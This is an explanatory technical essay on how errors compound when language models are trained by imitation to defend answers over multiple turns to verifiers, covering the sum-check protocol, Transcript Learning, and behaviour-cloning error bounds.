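# Compounding error when models learn multi-turn justification from demonstrations

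## What does it mean to justify an answer over several turns?

A language model that answers a question can also defend its answer over several turns to a program that checks proofs, a procedure that asks questions, or a person deciding whether to believe it. Developers can teach this by imitation, collecting records of exchanges in which the defence succeeded and training the model to reproduce them. Imitation has a well-studied weakness called compounding error. A learner that makes a small mistake early on lands in a situation its examples never covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake. When a model defends an answer, its earlier replies are part of that situation, because it reads the whole exchange so far before writing the next turn.

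A small example shows the difficulty. A model receives the polynomial F(u, v) = 2u + v + 3uv and must add its values at the four points where u and v are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the model correctly answers 9. A program then checks this answer by querying the model over several turns. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100.

The program first requests F(u, 0) + F(u, 1) as a formula in u. The correct reply is 7u + 1, but the model mistakenly sends 5u + 2. The program substitutes 0 and 1 for u, gets 2 and 7, and continues because they add up to 9, as claimed. It then draws a random number, say 4, and makes its second request, for F(4, v) as a formula in v.

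The correct second reply is 13v + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 29. The program compares that total with the value of the model's first reply, 5u + 2, at u = 4, which is 22. The two don't match, so the program rejects, even though the answer 9 was right. Suppose the model instead changes its second reply to match the first and sends 6v + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. The program then draws another random number for v and checks the reply by computing F itself at that point. Two different straight lines share at most one point, so the false reply passes with a chance of at most 1 in 101.

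In every record of a flawless defence, the reply that is true of F also fits the earlier turns. After the slip, the true reply no longer fits them, and none of the records contain an example of how to respond.

The model in this exchange is the *prover* and the program is the *verifier*. The answer, the two queries and the two replies together form the *transcript*. The example adds only four numbers, but the same procedure works for a polynomial in N variables, where the sum has 2^N terms. The verifier then asks about N formulas and evaluates F only once. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised this procedure, which is called the sum-check protocol. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) states its guarantee. If the claimed sum is wrong, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − Nd/q, where d is the degree of the polynomial and q is the size of the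 number system. In the example, N = 2, d = 2 and q = 101, so a wrong sum is accepted at most 4% of the time. A larger q makes that chance negligible.

Sum-check is an *interactive proof*, a notion that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, adapt the definition to models that answer questions. The verifier is an efficient randomised algorithm, written by hand for one particular task, and it has to meet two conditions:

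- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover with which the verifier accepts the correct answer with probability 1, for every input.
- *Soundness*: for every input, every incorrect answer and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

Both are worst-case guarantees, and as Amit and colleagues point out, neither ensures that the verifier will accept an almost honest prover. In the exchange above, one wrong formula led the verifier to reject a correct answer. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a trained model by its *verifiability*, the probability over typical inputs that the verifier accepts the model's own answer and defence. They call a model with high verifiability self-proving. With a sound verifier, compounding error lowers verifiability, because the verifier rejects true answers when their defences contain errors. It does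 not endanger the user, who will very rarely accept a false answer whatever the model does.

### Three settings

How much a mistake matters depends on who is checking. In an interactive proof, the verifier is a fixed program with a proven soundness error. Developers have its code and can run it against the model as often as they like. It accepts or rejects only at the end and gives the prover no guidance before then. In sum-check, the prover also cannot change a reply after sending it.

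A model working with a proof assistant has more chances to correct its mistakes. Lean, the best-known proof assistant in current AI research, is a language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a Lean file to edit. After each edit, the file is compiled, and the model receives error messages and a list of the goals it still has to prove. When the model submits the file, a separate validator compares it with the original statement and rejects unfinished steps and added assumptions. After a rejection, another model call summarizes the progress and failed attempts, and work resumes from the current file. Successful attempts used up to 1,123 of these summaries. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the system proved 670 of the 672 university competition problems in the PutnamBench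 collection, in a single run per problem.

A mistake in Lean usually wastes some time, since the compiler reports it and the model can overwrite it. But the compiler checks a proof only against the formal statement as written, so it cannot detect when that statement fails to express what its author meant. Moalla and colleagues found several such statements in a public collection of conjectures. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis, and their system produced a short disproof of it.

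Argument before a judge, whether a person or a learned model, comes with no such guarantee. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compare the two usual formats. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge questions it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read debates, but did not improve after consultancies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model cross-examines another, acknowledges that the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and that the verifier may overlook a valid objection.

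A verifier can fall somewhere between a program and a judge. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use a person as the verifier but make acceptance depend on checks with known odds. Their running example is a conference organiser reviewing a schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists the J requirements the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and asks the model for the relevant records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in J chance of hitting it, whatever the model replies. The organiser may also misread a record. Given bounds on both kinds of error, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level fixed in advance.

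Their guarantee is weaker for a true claim. If the round budget allows enough passed checks, the probability of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model replies adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. If both chances are 99% in every round, the guaranteed probability after twenty rounds is only about 67%. A longer review therefore protects better against false claims but raises the risk that a true one is not accepted, even when the model gets no worse as the exchange goes on.

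### The exchange as a sequence of decisions

Imitation learning theory studies sequences of decisions, and a transcript fits that form quite directly. The *state* is everything so far, including the question, the answer, and all queries and replies up to the query now awaiting a reply. The *action* is the model's next turn, and the first action is the answer. The verifier's next query, which may be random, completes the new state. The *reward* is 1 if the verifier accepts at the end and 0 otherwise. In the sum-check example, the model's third decision was its reply to the second query, and the state consisted of F, the answer 9, the first request, the faulty formula 5u + 2 and the number 4. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here the policy is the model, and its average reward over typical inputs is exactly its verifiability.

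*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for agents that repair software. Tool output replaces the verifier's queries, and a test suite determines the final reward of 0 or 1. Much of the evidence on multi-turn imitation comes from such software agents. Like a prover, they have a growing history and a single reward at the end. But no verifier questions them, and passing tests doesn't prove that their code is correct, so results about them apply to proofs and arguments only by analogy.

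A robot that strays from its path can often steer back to a position the demonstrator once passed through, and from there the mistake no longer matters. When a prover corrects itself, the mistake and the correction both stay in the transcript, which therefore still differs from any flawless defence. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) make a similar observation about software agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. An agent can drift away from its training examples through the state of the codebase and through its own text, because each turn takes all previous turns as input, including the agent's recorded reasoning. Condensing the record, as h1 does after each rejection, removes some of that text but also produces a new kind of state.

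The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an exchange. A step can be a whole turn or a single *token*, one of the words or word fragments that a language model produces in sequence. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formulations. When steps are tokens, each action is one token, and the next state is the previous state with that token added, until the turn ends and a block of outside text is added all at once. When steps are turns, each action is an entire reply. The sum-check exchange has a horizon of three turns, or 600 tokens if the model writes out its working and uses 200 tokens per turn.

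Error rates also depend on the unit. If each token went wrong independently with probability 1%, a 200-token reply would contain at least one error 87% of the time, so a 1% error rate per token is very different from a 1% error rate per turn. A turn can also depart from the expert's tokens without being wrong, since the same formula can appear in many wordings. To interpret a claim about how errors grow with H, we need to know which steps H counts and what qualifies as an error.

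### Learning from someone else's histories

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, is supervised training to reproduce the expert's next step in recorded transcripts. For language models this is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token the expert wrote, given the expert's preceding tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, attributes the problem to training on states from the expert's transcripts when the model must continue from its own output in use.

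*Covariate shift* is the gap between those two sets of histories. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced the correction method DAgger, describes it as a violation of standard supervised learning's assumption that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Here, the learner's predictions affect the inputs it sees later. This matters for the twenty-round calculation above because the product bound of Zhang and colleagues requires the model to be reliable at every history the exchange can reach, including those with earlier errors that nobody noticed. Measuring 99% reliability on the expert's transcripts does not establish this, since reliability after an error could be far lower.

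Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* that public collections of Lean proofs keep the finished proof and omit the failed attempts, so a model trained on them sees very few examples of how to read an error message and continue. They had to create such examples by making about 260,000 faulty versions of some 39,000 correct proofs. The errors they introduced are plausible, but they are not the ones a particular model would make in its own attempts.

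Data are *on-policy* when the histories in them come from the model in training. *Reinforcement learning* uses such data: the model produces whole exchanges, the verifier scores them, and training makes the turns in successful exchanges more likely. An expert can also work on on-policy histories, by supplying the turn it would have taken at each point the model reached. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this online imitation, as opposed to offline imitation from a fixed set of recordings. The methods differ in whose histories they use and where the training signal comes from:

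| Method | Histories in training | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's | The expert's next turn |
| Expert correction (DAgger) | Increasingly the model's own | The expert's next turn |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own | The verifier's verdict on the exchange |

The central question is when behaviour cloning is reliable despite covariate shift. A model can go wrong after its own mistakes, but how often it makes the first mistake, and how much reward it loses as a result, depends on the model, the length of the exchange and the verifier. Where cloning falls short, the model can train on turns it has produced itself, using either an expert's corrections or reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts.

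## What does a model learn by imitating accepted transcripts?

Amit and colleagues devised Transcript Learning, which is behaviour cloning for provers. They train a model on complete exchanges that ended in acceptance, so that it learns to write both an answer and its defence. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), the retitled NeurIPS version of the work, includes a theorem about when the method succeeds and an experiment with a small model. The theorem covers exchanges with any number of rounds, but the experiment uses only one round.

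### From verifiability to correctness

Training aims for high verifiability. The verifiability of a model with parameters θ, written ver(θ), is the probability that the verifier accepts, taken over the random choice of a question from a fixed distribution, the model's sampling and the verifier's random queries.

A model with high verifiability must also answer most questions correctly. The verifier accepts in only two cases: either the answer is right, or it is wrong and the verifier has made a mistake. The second case has a probability of at most s, the soundness error. Verifiability is therefore at most the probability of a correct answer plus s, which rearranges to

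Pr[correct answer] ≥ ver(θ) − s.

In the sum-check example, s was about 4%, so a verifiability of 95% would guarantee at least 91% correct answers. However, a model that never learned to write a proof can answer every question correctly and still have a verifiability of zero.

### Where the transcripts come from

One source of accepted transcripts is an honest prover that runs fast enough to produce them in bulk. *Lecture 13* (Zhao and Kang, 2026) gives cost as the reason to train a model to do the same job. These are notes on a lecture by Orr Paradise, one of the method's four inventors. The honest prover has to handle every possible question, including the hardest, whereas the model only needs to handle the questions that typically come up, and may be cheaper to run. The developer pays for the transcripts and the training once and can then discard the prover. Zhao and Kang add that developers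 very rarely generate transcripts with an honest prover, because of the expense.

Training needs only the transcripts, and Paradise (2026) points out in *Self-Proving Models* that a generator of honest transcripts is a weaker requirement than an honest prover. Transcripts can therefore come from a second source, a program that generates the solution before the problem. For example, factoring a large number is hard but multiplying primes is easy, so the program can choose some primes, multiply them, and record the product as the question and the primes as the answer.

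The drawback is that the program's design determines which questions appear. If it always multiplies two primes of similar size, the training data will include few of the numbers that people might want to factor. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the questions were constructed instead of a general skill. They recommend diverse generators and testing the model on inputs outside the training distribution.

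They also require that there be no distribution shift at inference time, when the trained model is in use. The questions must therefore come from the same distribution as in training. Covariate shift can still arise when the questions stay the same.

### The training step

Paradise calls the training step *Transcript Cloning*. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Draw a question and an accepted transcript for it.
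2. Go through the tokens that the honest prover wrote. For each one, give the model everything that precedes it in the transcript and compute α, the probability that the model assigns to the honest token. The verifier's queries serve only as context, and the model does not learn to predict them.
3. For each of these tokens, compute the gradient of log α, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise log α fastest.
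4. Add up the gradients, multiply the sum by the product of all the α's and by a small learning rate λ, and add the result to the parameters.

For a transcript with n prover tokens, the update is

θ ← θ + λ · (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ) · (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + … + ∇log αₙ).

After the last iteration, the method returns the average of all the parameter vectors it has passed through.

Without the product of the α's, this update would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises *cross-entropy*, the average of −log α over the honest tokens. The product is the probability that the model would reproduce the whole transcript token for token when writing its own replies to the same queries. The average of this probability over questions and honest transcripts is the *agreement*, A(θ). The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the weighted update follows the gradient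 of the agreement on average.

Agreement is a lower bound on verifiability, that is, ver(θ) ≥ A(θ). The verifier accepts whenever the model reproduces an honest transcript, and it may accept other transcripts too.

This bound explains how training on a demonstrator's histories can give a guarantee about a model that has to continue from its own. To reproduce a transcript, the model must write each token correctly after writing all the earlier ones correctly, so only the honest histories matter. What the model would do after a slip does not affect agreement, because a single different token already counts as complete failure and compounding error cannot make that worse.

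The drawback is that the standard is very strict. Suppose the model assigns the same probability to every honest token in the sum-check exchange, which has 600 prover tokens. That probability has to be about 99.99% for an agreement of 95%. The weight in the update also shrinks with length. At 99% per token, the weight over 600 tokens is about 0.0024, so the update is roughly 400 times smaller than it would be without the weight.

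### How much the bound can miss

Agreement can be far below verifiability when a question has several acceptable transcripts. Suppose k different transcripts would satisfy the verifier and the generator picks one uniformly at random. Whatever the model writes, it matches the generator's transcript with probability at most 1/k, so agreement cannot exceed 1/k even when verifiability is 1. With ten acceptable transcripts, for example, an exact copy of the generator has a verifiability of 1 but an agreement of only 10%.

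The ceiling disappears if the generator always gives the same replies to the same question and queries. Amit and colleagues note that an honest prover can be deterministic without any loss, since it can fix its best random choices in advance. That works well for a program that computes formulas but is less realistic for arguments in ordinary language, because people rarely word an argument the same way twice.

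The weighted update and cross-entropy also lead to different models when the generator varies its replies. Suppose it writes transcript A 60% of the time and transcript B 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts both. A model that always writes A has the highest agreement, 60%. A model that copies the 60/40 split has the lowest cross-entropy, but its agreement is 52%. Both models have a verifiability of 1.

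### The convergence theorem

The theorem gives conditions under which Transcript Learning produces a model whose expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is an error level chosen in advance and the expectation is over the random training samples. Besides a supply of honest transcripts, it makes four assumptions:

- *Concave agreement*: A(θ) is a concave and differentiable function of the parameters, so training cannot get stuck at a peak lower than the best one.
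- *Lipschitz logits*: the logits, here the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities, change at a limited rate as the parameters change. Their gradients have a norm of at most B_Lip.
- *A good parameter vector of bounded norm*: some θ* with norm below B_Norm has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- *Bounded communication*: the prover sends at most C tokens in any exchange.

The following number of samples is then enough:

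N ≥ 4 · C² · B_Norm² · B_Lip² / ε².

The proof treats training as stochastic gradient ascent, the standard method of maximizing a function using noisy estimates of its gradient. By a textbook result, the average of N steps falls short of the best available value by at most B_Norm · G / √N, where G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient estimates. Here each estimate is a sum of at most C gradients, each no larger than B_Lip, multiplied by a product of probabilities that cannot exceed 1. So G is at most C · B_Lip, and the N above makes the shortfall at most ε/2. The good parameter vector may also fall short of perfect agreement by ε/2, so agreement is at least 1 − ε. Verifiability is at least as high as agreement, so it is also at least 1 − ε.

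Doubling the number of prover tokens therefore quadruples the sample count if everything else stays the same. Only the total number of tokens matters, so ten replies of 20 tokens count the same as one reply of 200. Amit and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer proof systems with little communication. But the formula gives a sufficient number of samples, and its C² factor comes from a worst-case bound on the gradient estimates, so longer transcripts may need fewer samples than the formula gives.

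Concavity is the least realistic assumption. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for deep neural networks in general, and defend it as a simplification that makes the analysis possible. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, and any function that is concave and nonnegative over the whole parameter space must be constant. The assumption can therefore be useful only within a limited region, such as the ball of radius B_Norm in which they place the search, and training would have to stay inside that region.

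The third condition is a form of *realizability*, the assumption that the model class contains a policy as good as the one being imitated. Amit and colleagues' informal statement of the theorem requires only a parameter vector with high verifiability, but the formal version requires one with high agreement. The difference matters when a question has several acceptable transcripts. If the generator chooses uniformly between two for every question, agreement is at most 1/2. The condition can then hold only if ε is at least 1, and the theorem guarantees only that verifiability is at least 0, which is always true.

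### Greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested the method on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The model receives x₀ and x₁, both at most 10,000, and writes its answer y followed by a proof. The proof consists of two integers z₀ and z₁, called Bézout coefficients, for which

z₀ · x₀ + z₁ · x₁ = y.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that y divides both inputs. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the coefficients are 1 and −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both inputs also divides the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore y, so no common divisor is larger than y. This means no prover can pass both checks with a wrong answer, and the soundness error is exactly 0.

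This proof takes one round, and the verifier sends no queries. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write a short string without a wrong token. It does not test drift over several turns, because there is no later query whose answer must fit an earlier mistake. Mistakes can still carry over from one token to the next, because the model reads its own output. For 46 and 39, the answer is 1 and the coefficients are z₀ = −11 and z₁ = 13. If the model leaves out the minus sign and writes 11 for z₀, no integer z₁ can complete the proof.

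Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on this task alone. The honest transcripts came from the extended Euclidean algorithm, which computes the divisor and the coefficients together. The verifier would also accept other coefficients, such as 4 and −5 for 212 and 159, but the algorithm always produces the same ones for a given pair, so the 1/k ceiling does not apply. Training used 100,000 batches of 1,024 transcripts, and the test used 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

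| Training data | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs (Transcript Learning) | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, intermediate steps and proofs | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer with a faulty proof in 38.5% of cases. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on the 60.3% is about three percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

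A likely explanation is that the answer is much easier to predict than the proof. Many pairs of numbers have the same small GCD, such as 1 for any pair with no common prime factor. The notation also helps, because Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210 (2 · 3 · 5 · 7), where the last digit alone shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. They chose this base because François Charton had found that transformers learn the GCD better in bases with many prime factors.

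The coefficients depend on the full values of both inputs and vary widely from pair to pair. They also have to be exact, since changing either one by 1 breaks the equation. In base 210, each coefficient takes up three or four tokens: a sign, one or two digits and an end marker. The whole proof is six to eight tokens long, and the model completed it for about 61% of the questions it answered correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over those tokens, it would get each one right 92% to 94% of the time, which is low enough for even a very short proof to fail often.

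### Writing out the steps

The last row of the table shows the effect of *annotated transcripts*, which include some of the working behind each reply. For 46 and 39, the Euclidean algorithm makes a series of divisions with remainder:

- 46 = 1 · 39 + 7
- 39 = 5 · 7 + 4
- 7 = 1 · 4 + 3
- 4 = 1 · 3 + 1
- 3 = 3 · 1 + 0

Alongside these divisions, the extended version updates a running coefficient, which takes the values 1, 0, 1, −5, 6 and finally −11. A model trained on plain transcripts has to produce −11 directly. An annotated transcript first lists the quotients, remainders and running coefficients for up to T steps, and then gives the final pair.

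When in use, the trained model also writes out these steps, and a simple program called an *extractor* removes them before the reply goes to the verifier. The verifier checks the same two numbers as before, so soundness is unchanged. In an exchange with several rounds, the model would keep the full annotated replies in its history while the verifier received the shortened ones. A mistake in these steps could then influence later turns without the verifier seeing it, a possibility the one-round experiment could not test.

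Annotation raised verifiability from 60.3% to 96.0% in the same number of training batches. Reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts also raised verifiability, but far more slowly. Verifiability increased with T, and the models learned to do more than carry out the steps they wrote down. A model limited to those steps could prove its answer only when the algorithm finishes within T steps. Amit and colleagues calculated how often that happens for each T, and every annotated model proved its answers more often than that.

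This result is hard to predict from the theorem's sample count, which rises with the number of tokens. In one example from Amit and colleagues, for 46 and 39 in base 10 with T = 3, the answer and proof grow from 11 tokens to 40. With the other constants unchanged, the theorem's sample count would be about 13 times as large. In the experiment, though, the longer transcripts were much easier to imitate, presumably because each token needed less hidden calculation, so the number of tokens alone is a poor measure of difficulty when each token can become easier to produce.

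### Which loss did the experiment use?

The theorem applies to the weighted update, but the experiment probably used ordinary cross-entropy. Amit and colleagues name their optimiser, AdamW, but refer to "the loss" without defining it. They published their code on GitHub as *Self-Proving Models*, and its description mentions no special loss. The code adapts nanoGPT, a training program by Andrej Karpathy that uses cross-entropy by default.

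The weighted update would also have barely changed the model at first. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 210 tokens has about a 10⁻²¹ chance of reproducing a nine-token answer and proof. The update multiplies the gradients by this probability, so the first ones would be vanishingly small. The 60.3% is therefore better read as a result about behaviour cloning in general than as a test of the theorem.

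Cross-entropy still comes with a bound of its own. For each transcript, add up −log α over all the prover's tokens, and let L be the average of these totals over new questions from the same distribution. An average of probabilities is never smaller than e raised to the average of their logarithms, a case of Jensen's inequality, so

ver(θ) ≥ A(θ) ≥ e^(−L).

This holds without concavity or any other assumption about how training finds the parameters. If L is 0.05, verifiability is at least 95%. But L is the total loss over the whole exchange, so for a 600-token defence, L is that low only if the average loss per token is below about 0.00008.

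## How fast can imitation errors grow with the number of turns?

A model that imitates accepted transcripts almost perfectly still makes occasional mistakes, and a longer exchange gives it more chances to make them. Behaviour cloning is known for errors that grow with the square of the number of steps, which happens when every step earns its own reward. Error grows more slowly when the prover is judged only once, at the end, and under some conditions the error bound does not depend on the length of the exchange.

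### Counting up to the first departure

We assume the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same reply to the same history. L now stands for the rate at which the model would choose a different next step from the expert's, measured on histories from the expert's own transcripts and averaged over the H steps of an exchange.

Next, let the expert and the model answer the same question side by side, and let the verifier send both the same random queries for as long as their replies match. Until the first mismatch, the model's history is identical to the expert's, so the disagreement rates measured on expert histories still apply. The chance that the first mismatch comes at a particular step is at most the disagreement rate at that step. Adding up these chances over all H steps gives

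Pr[the model departs from the expert somewhere] ≤ H · L.

If the total reward for an exchange lies between 0 and R, a departure costs at most R. The expected loss, which is the expert's average reward minus the model's and also goes by the name of *regret*, therefore satisfies

expected loss ≤ R · H · L.

As with agreement, the model's behaviour after a mistake does not matter, because the bound assumes the worst from the first departure on.

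With 50 turns per exchange and an L of 0.001, the model departs from the expert in at most 5% of exchanges. If only the final verdict counts, R is 1, and the verifier accepts the model at most 5 percentage points less often than the expert. If a judge awards up to one point per turn, R is 50, and the model can lose up to 2.5 of the 50 points.

Both limits are 5% of the maximum, but they grow at different rates. With 100 turns and the same L, the limit on lost acceptance doubles to 10 percentage points, while the limit on lost points quadruples to 10 out of 100.

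The second case produces the well-known quadratic growth, which Ross and Bagnell (2010) established in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* states their bound on the extra cost as T²ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the disagreement rate and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The bound is quadratic because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can then spoil up to T steps. With a single verdict, a mistake can spoil only one reward, so one factor of T disappears.

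Quadratic growth can happen. The same paper cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. With an error rate of 0.1% on correct histories, his formula gives an expected 1.2 mistakes in 50 steps and 4.7 in 100, because one wrong output makes later ones wrong too. If mistakes stayed isolated, the expected numbers would be 0.05 and 0.1.

The bound also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, fifty turns of 200 tokens make 10,000 steps. With a disagreement rate of 0.1% per token, H · L is then 10, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would require a rate of 0.0005% per token.

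### Why length can drop out

The bound R · H · L takes L as given. But L depends on training, and longer transcripts contain more steps to train on. Foster and colleagues take this into account in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* For a deterministic expert, they show that cloning with logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, has an expected loss of order

R · log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of transcripts and |Π| is the number of policies in the model class. The logarithm measures how much there is to learn. H does not appear separately, although R may grow with it.

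A simplified case shows why. Suppose every policy in the class is deterministic, and training selects one that matches the expert at every step of all n transcripts. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction p of transcripts would match all n with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The class contains |Π| policies, so the chance that any such policy matches all n is at most |Π| · e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives p = log(|Π|/δ)/n. The calculation treats each transcript as one example, either matched or not, so the number of steps does not appear in the bound.

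The older bound loses a factor of H because it uses the average L. In exchanges of 50 turns, an L of 0.001 could mean that 5% of exchanges contain one differing turn, or that 0.1% of exchanges differ at every turn and the rest don't differ at all. H · L is 5% in both cases, which equals the share of exchanges with any differing turn in the first case but is 50 times that share in the second.

### From token losses to whole transcripts

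Language models assign probabilities to tokens, so they rarely match an expert with certainty. With logarithmic loss, the token losses in a transcript sum to −log of the probability that the model would reproduce all of the expert's replies to the same queries. Minimising the total loss over all transcripts therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded replies jointly most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*.

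Maximum likelihood comes with a guarantee about the distance between two distributions over complete transcripts. Let P(τ) be the probability of transcript τ when the expert faces the verifier, and Q(τ) its probability when the model does. Foster and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance*, whose square, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

h² = 1 − Σ √(P(τ) · Q(τ)),

with the sum running over all possible transcripts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common. If the class contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training transcripts,

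h² ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The last step converts this distance into a probability of departure. Suppose the model reproduces the expert's replies with probability w in every exchange. Then h² = 1 − √w, and the probability of departure, 1 − w, is at most 2h². The same factor of two holds when w varies between exchanges. A departure adds at most R to the loss, so the expected loss is at most 2R · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

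This result requires realizability, since the expert's policy has to be in the class, and training has to find the maximum-likelihood policy. Whether length really drops out also depends on whether the model uses the same parameters at every step. Let D be the logarithm of the number of policies available for a single step. If all steps share their parameters, log|Π| is simply D. If each step has its own parameters, the choices multiply and log|Π| becomes H · D. The bounds then have these orders of magnitude:

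| | One final verdict (R = 1) | Up to one point per step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | D / n | H · D / n |
| Separate parameters for each step | H · D / n | H² · D / n |

A language model belongs in the first row because it applies the same network to every token, so each additional step in a transcript is another training example for the same parameters. If each step had separate parameters, it would have only n examples to learn from, however long the transcripts were. The error would then grow quadratically with the number of steps when each step earns a reward.

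The bound is far more useful for showing how error grows than for estimating actual error rates. The transformer that Amit and colleagues trained on greatest common divisors had 6.3 million parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, log|Π| is about 70 million. Training used about 102 million transcripts, so with R = 1 the bound on the expected loss is about 1.4, even ignoring δ. A loss of acceptance cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. The bound also cannot explain why annotation raised verifiability so much, since the numbers of parameters and transcripts stayed the same.

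*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) restates the result of Foster and colleagues and points out that logarithmic loss fails for deterministic experts with continuous actions, such as a robot's exact joint movements. Language models avoid this problem because they output tokens from a finite vocabulary.

### Experts who vary their replies

For a stochastic expert, which makes random choices, the general bound is weaker, of order R · √(log|Π|/n). Halving this bound takes four times as many transcripts, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. If R were 1 and log|Π|/n were 0.0001, the bound would be of order 0.01% for a deterministic expert and 1% for a stochastic one.

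The slower rate arises when an expert's random choices affect its reward. Suppose an expert chooses a good reply 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. A model that estimates these frequencies from a limited sample may choose the bad reply 11% of the time, and each extra bad reply lowers its reward. Foster and colleagues' full bound multiplies the slow term by a measure of how much the expert's reward varies with its choices. This measure is zero for a deterministic expert.

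It is also zero for an honest prover that the verifier always accepts, however much the prover's wording varies. If the verifier never rejects the expert but rejects the model with probability q, then the squared Hellinger distance h² is at least q/2. This directly bounds q by 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n, as for a deterministic expert.

In the theory of Transcript Learning, even a perfect copy of an expert has low agreement with it if the expert varies its replies. The Hellinger bound avoids this problem because it compares distributions, so it can still guarantee a verifiability close to 1.

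The guarantee requires an expert that succeeds whatever the verifier asks. If a developer instead used a weaker expert and discarded the transcripts the verifier rejected, the remaining transcripts would contain a disproportionate number of easy queries, so the model could still fail when the verifier draws new queries.

### What the experiments found

Foster and colleagues tested their predictions by cloning trained experts on control tasks, including a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, while varying episode length. Length had little effect on how far the clone fell short of the expert when they held the number of demonstrations fixed.

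In Foster and colleagues' language experiment, a small transformer learned to generate strings of correctly nested brackets, and string length did affect performance. They link this to the difficulty of the policy. A longer string can contain deeper nesting, so the model may have more to learn even though it uses the same parameters at every token. In the bound, log|Π| then rises with H, so the loss can grow with length without quadratic compounding.

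The same could happen to a prover. Fifty rounds of sum-check repeat one kind of calculation with different numbers, whereas the fiftieth turn of an argument before a judge may require a skill that the first turn did not. None of these experiments involved a verifier that asks questions, so they apply to proofs and arguments only by analogy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on length in similar control tasks and suggested that misspecification, where no policy in the class matches the expert, may be the main reason.

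### Would asking the expert help?

Better methods might in principle beat these bounds, especially if the learner can ask the expert for advice during its own exchanges. Ross and Bagnell supported their quadratic bound with an example in which a policy with a small error rate performs badly. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that behaviour cloning learns that example perfectly from a single transcript. The example proves that such policies exist, but not that a sensible learner would end up with one.

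Rajaraman and colleagues study problems with a finite number of states, S, and up to one point per step. They prove that for every learning method, some such problem gives an expected loss from N exchanges of at least order S · H²/N, or order H if that is smaller. When the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This agrees with the last cell of the table above, because the expert in this setting may act differently at every step.

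In this construction, any action other than the expert's leads to a dead end, where the learner earns no more reward. Some states are so rare that each has about a 37% chance of never appearing at a given step in N exchanges. A learner that later meets a state it hasn't seen has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses all the remaining reward.

Being able to query the expert does not help the learner. Once it departs from the expert's action, it is stuck in the dead end and can learn nothing about the other states. Its best plan is therefore to follow the expert's advice at every step, which produces N ordinary transcripts. A prover would face the same situation if the verifier ended the exchange at the first wrong reply, because there would be no later turns for an expert to correct.

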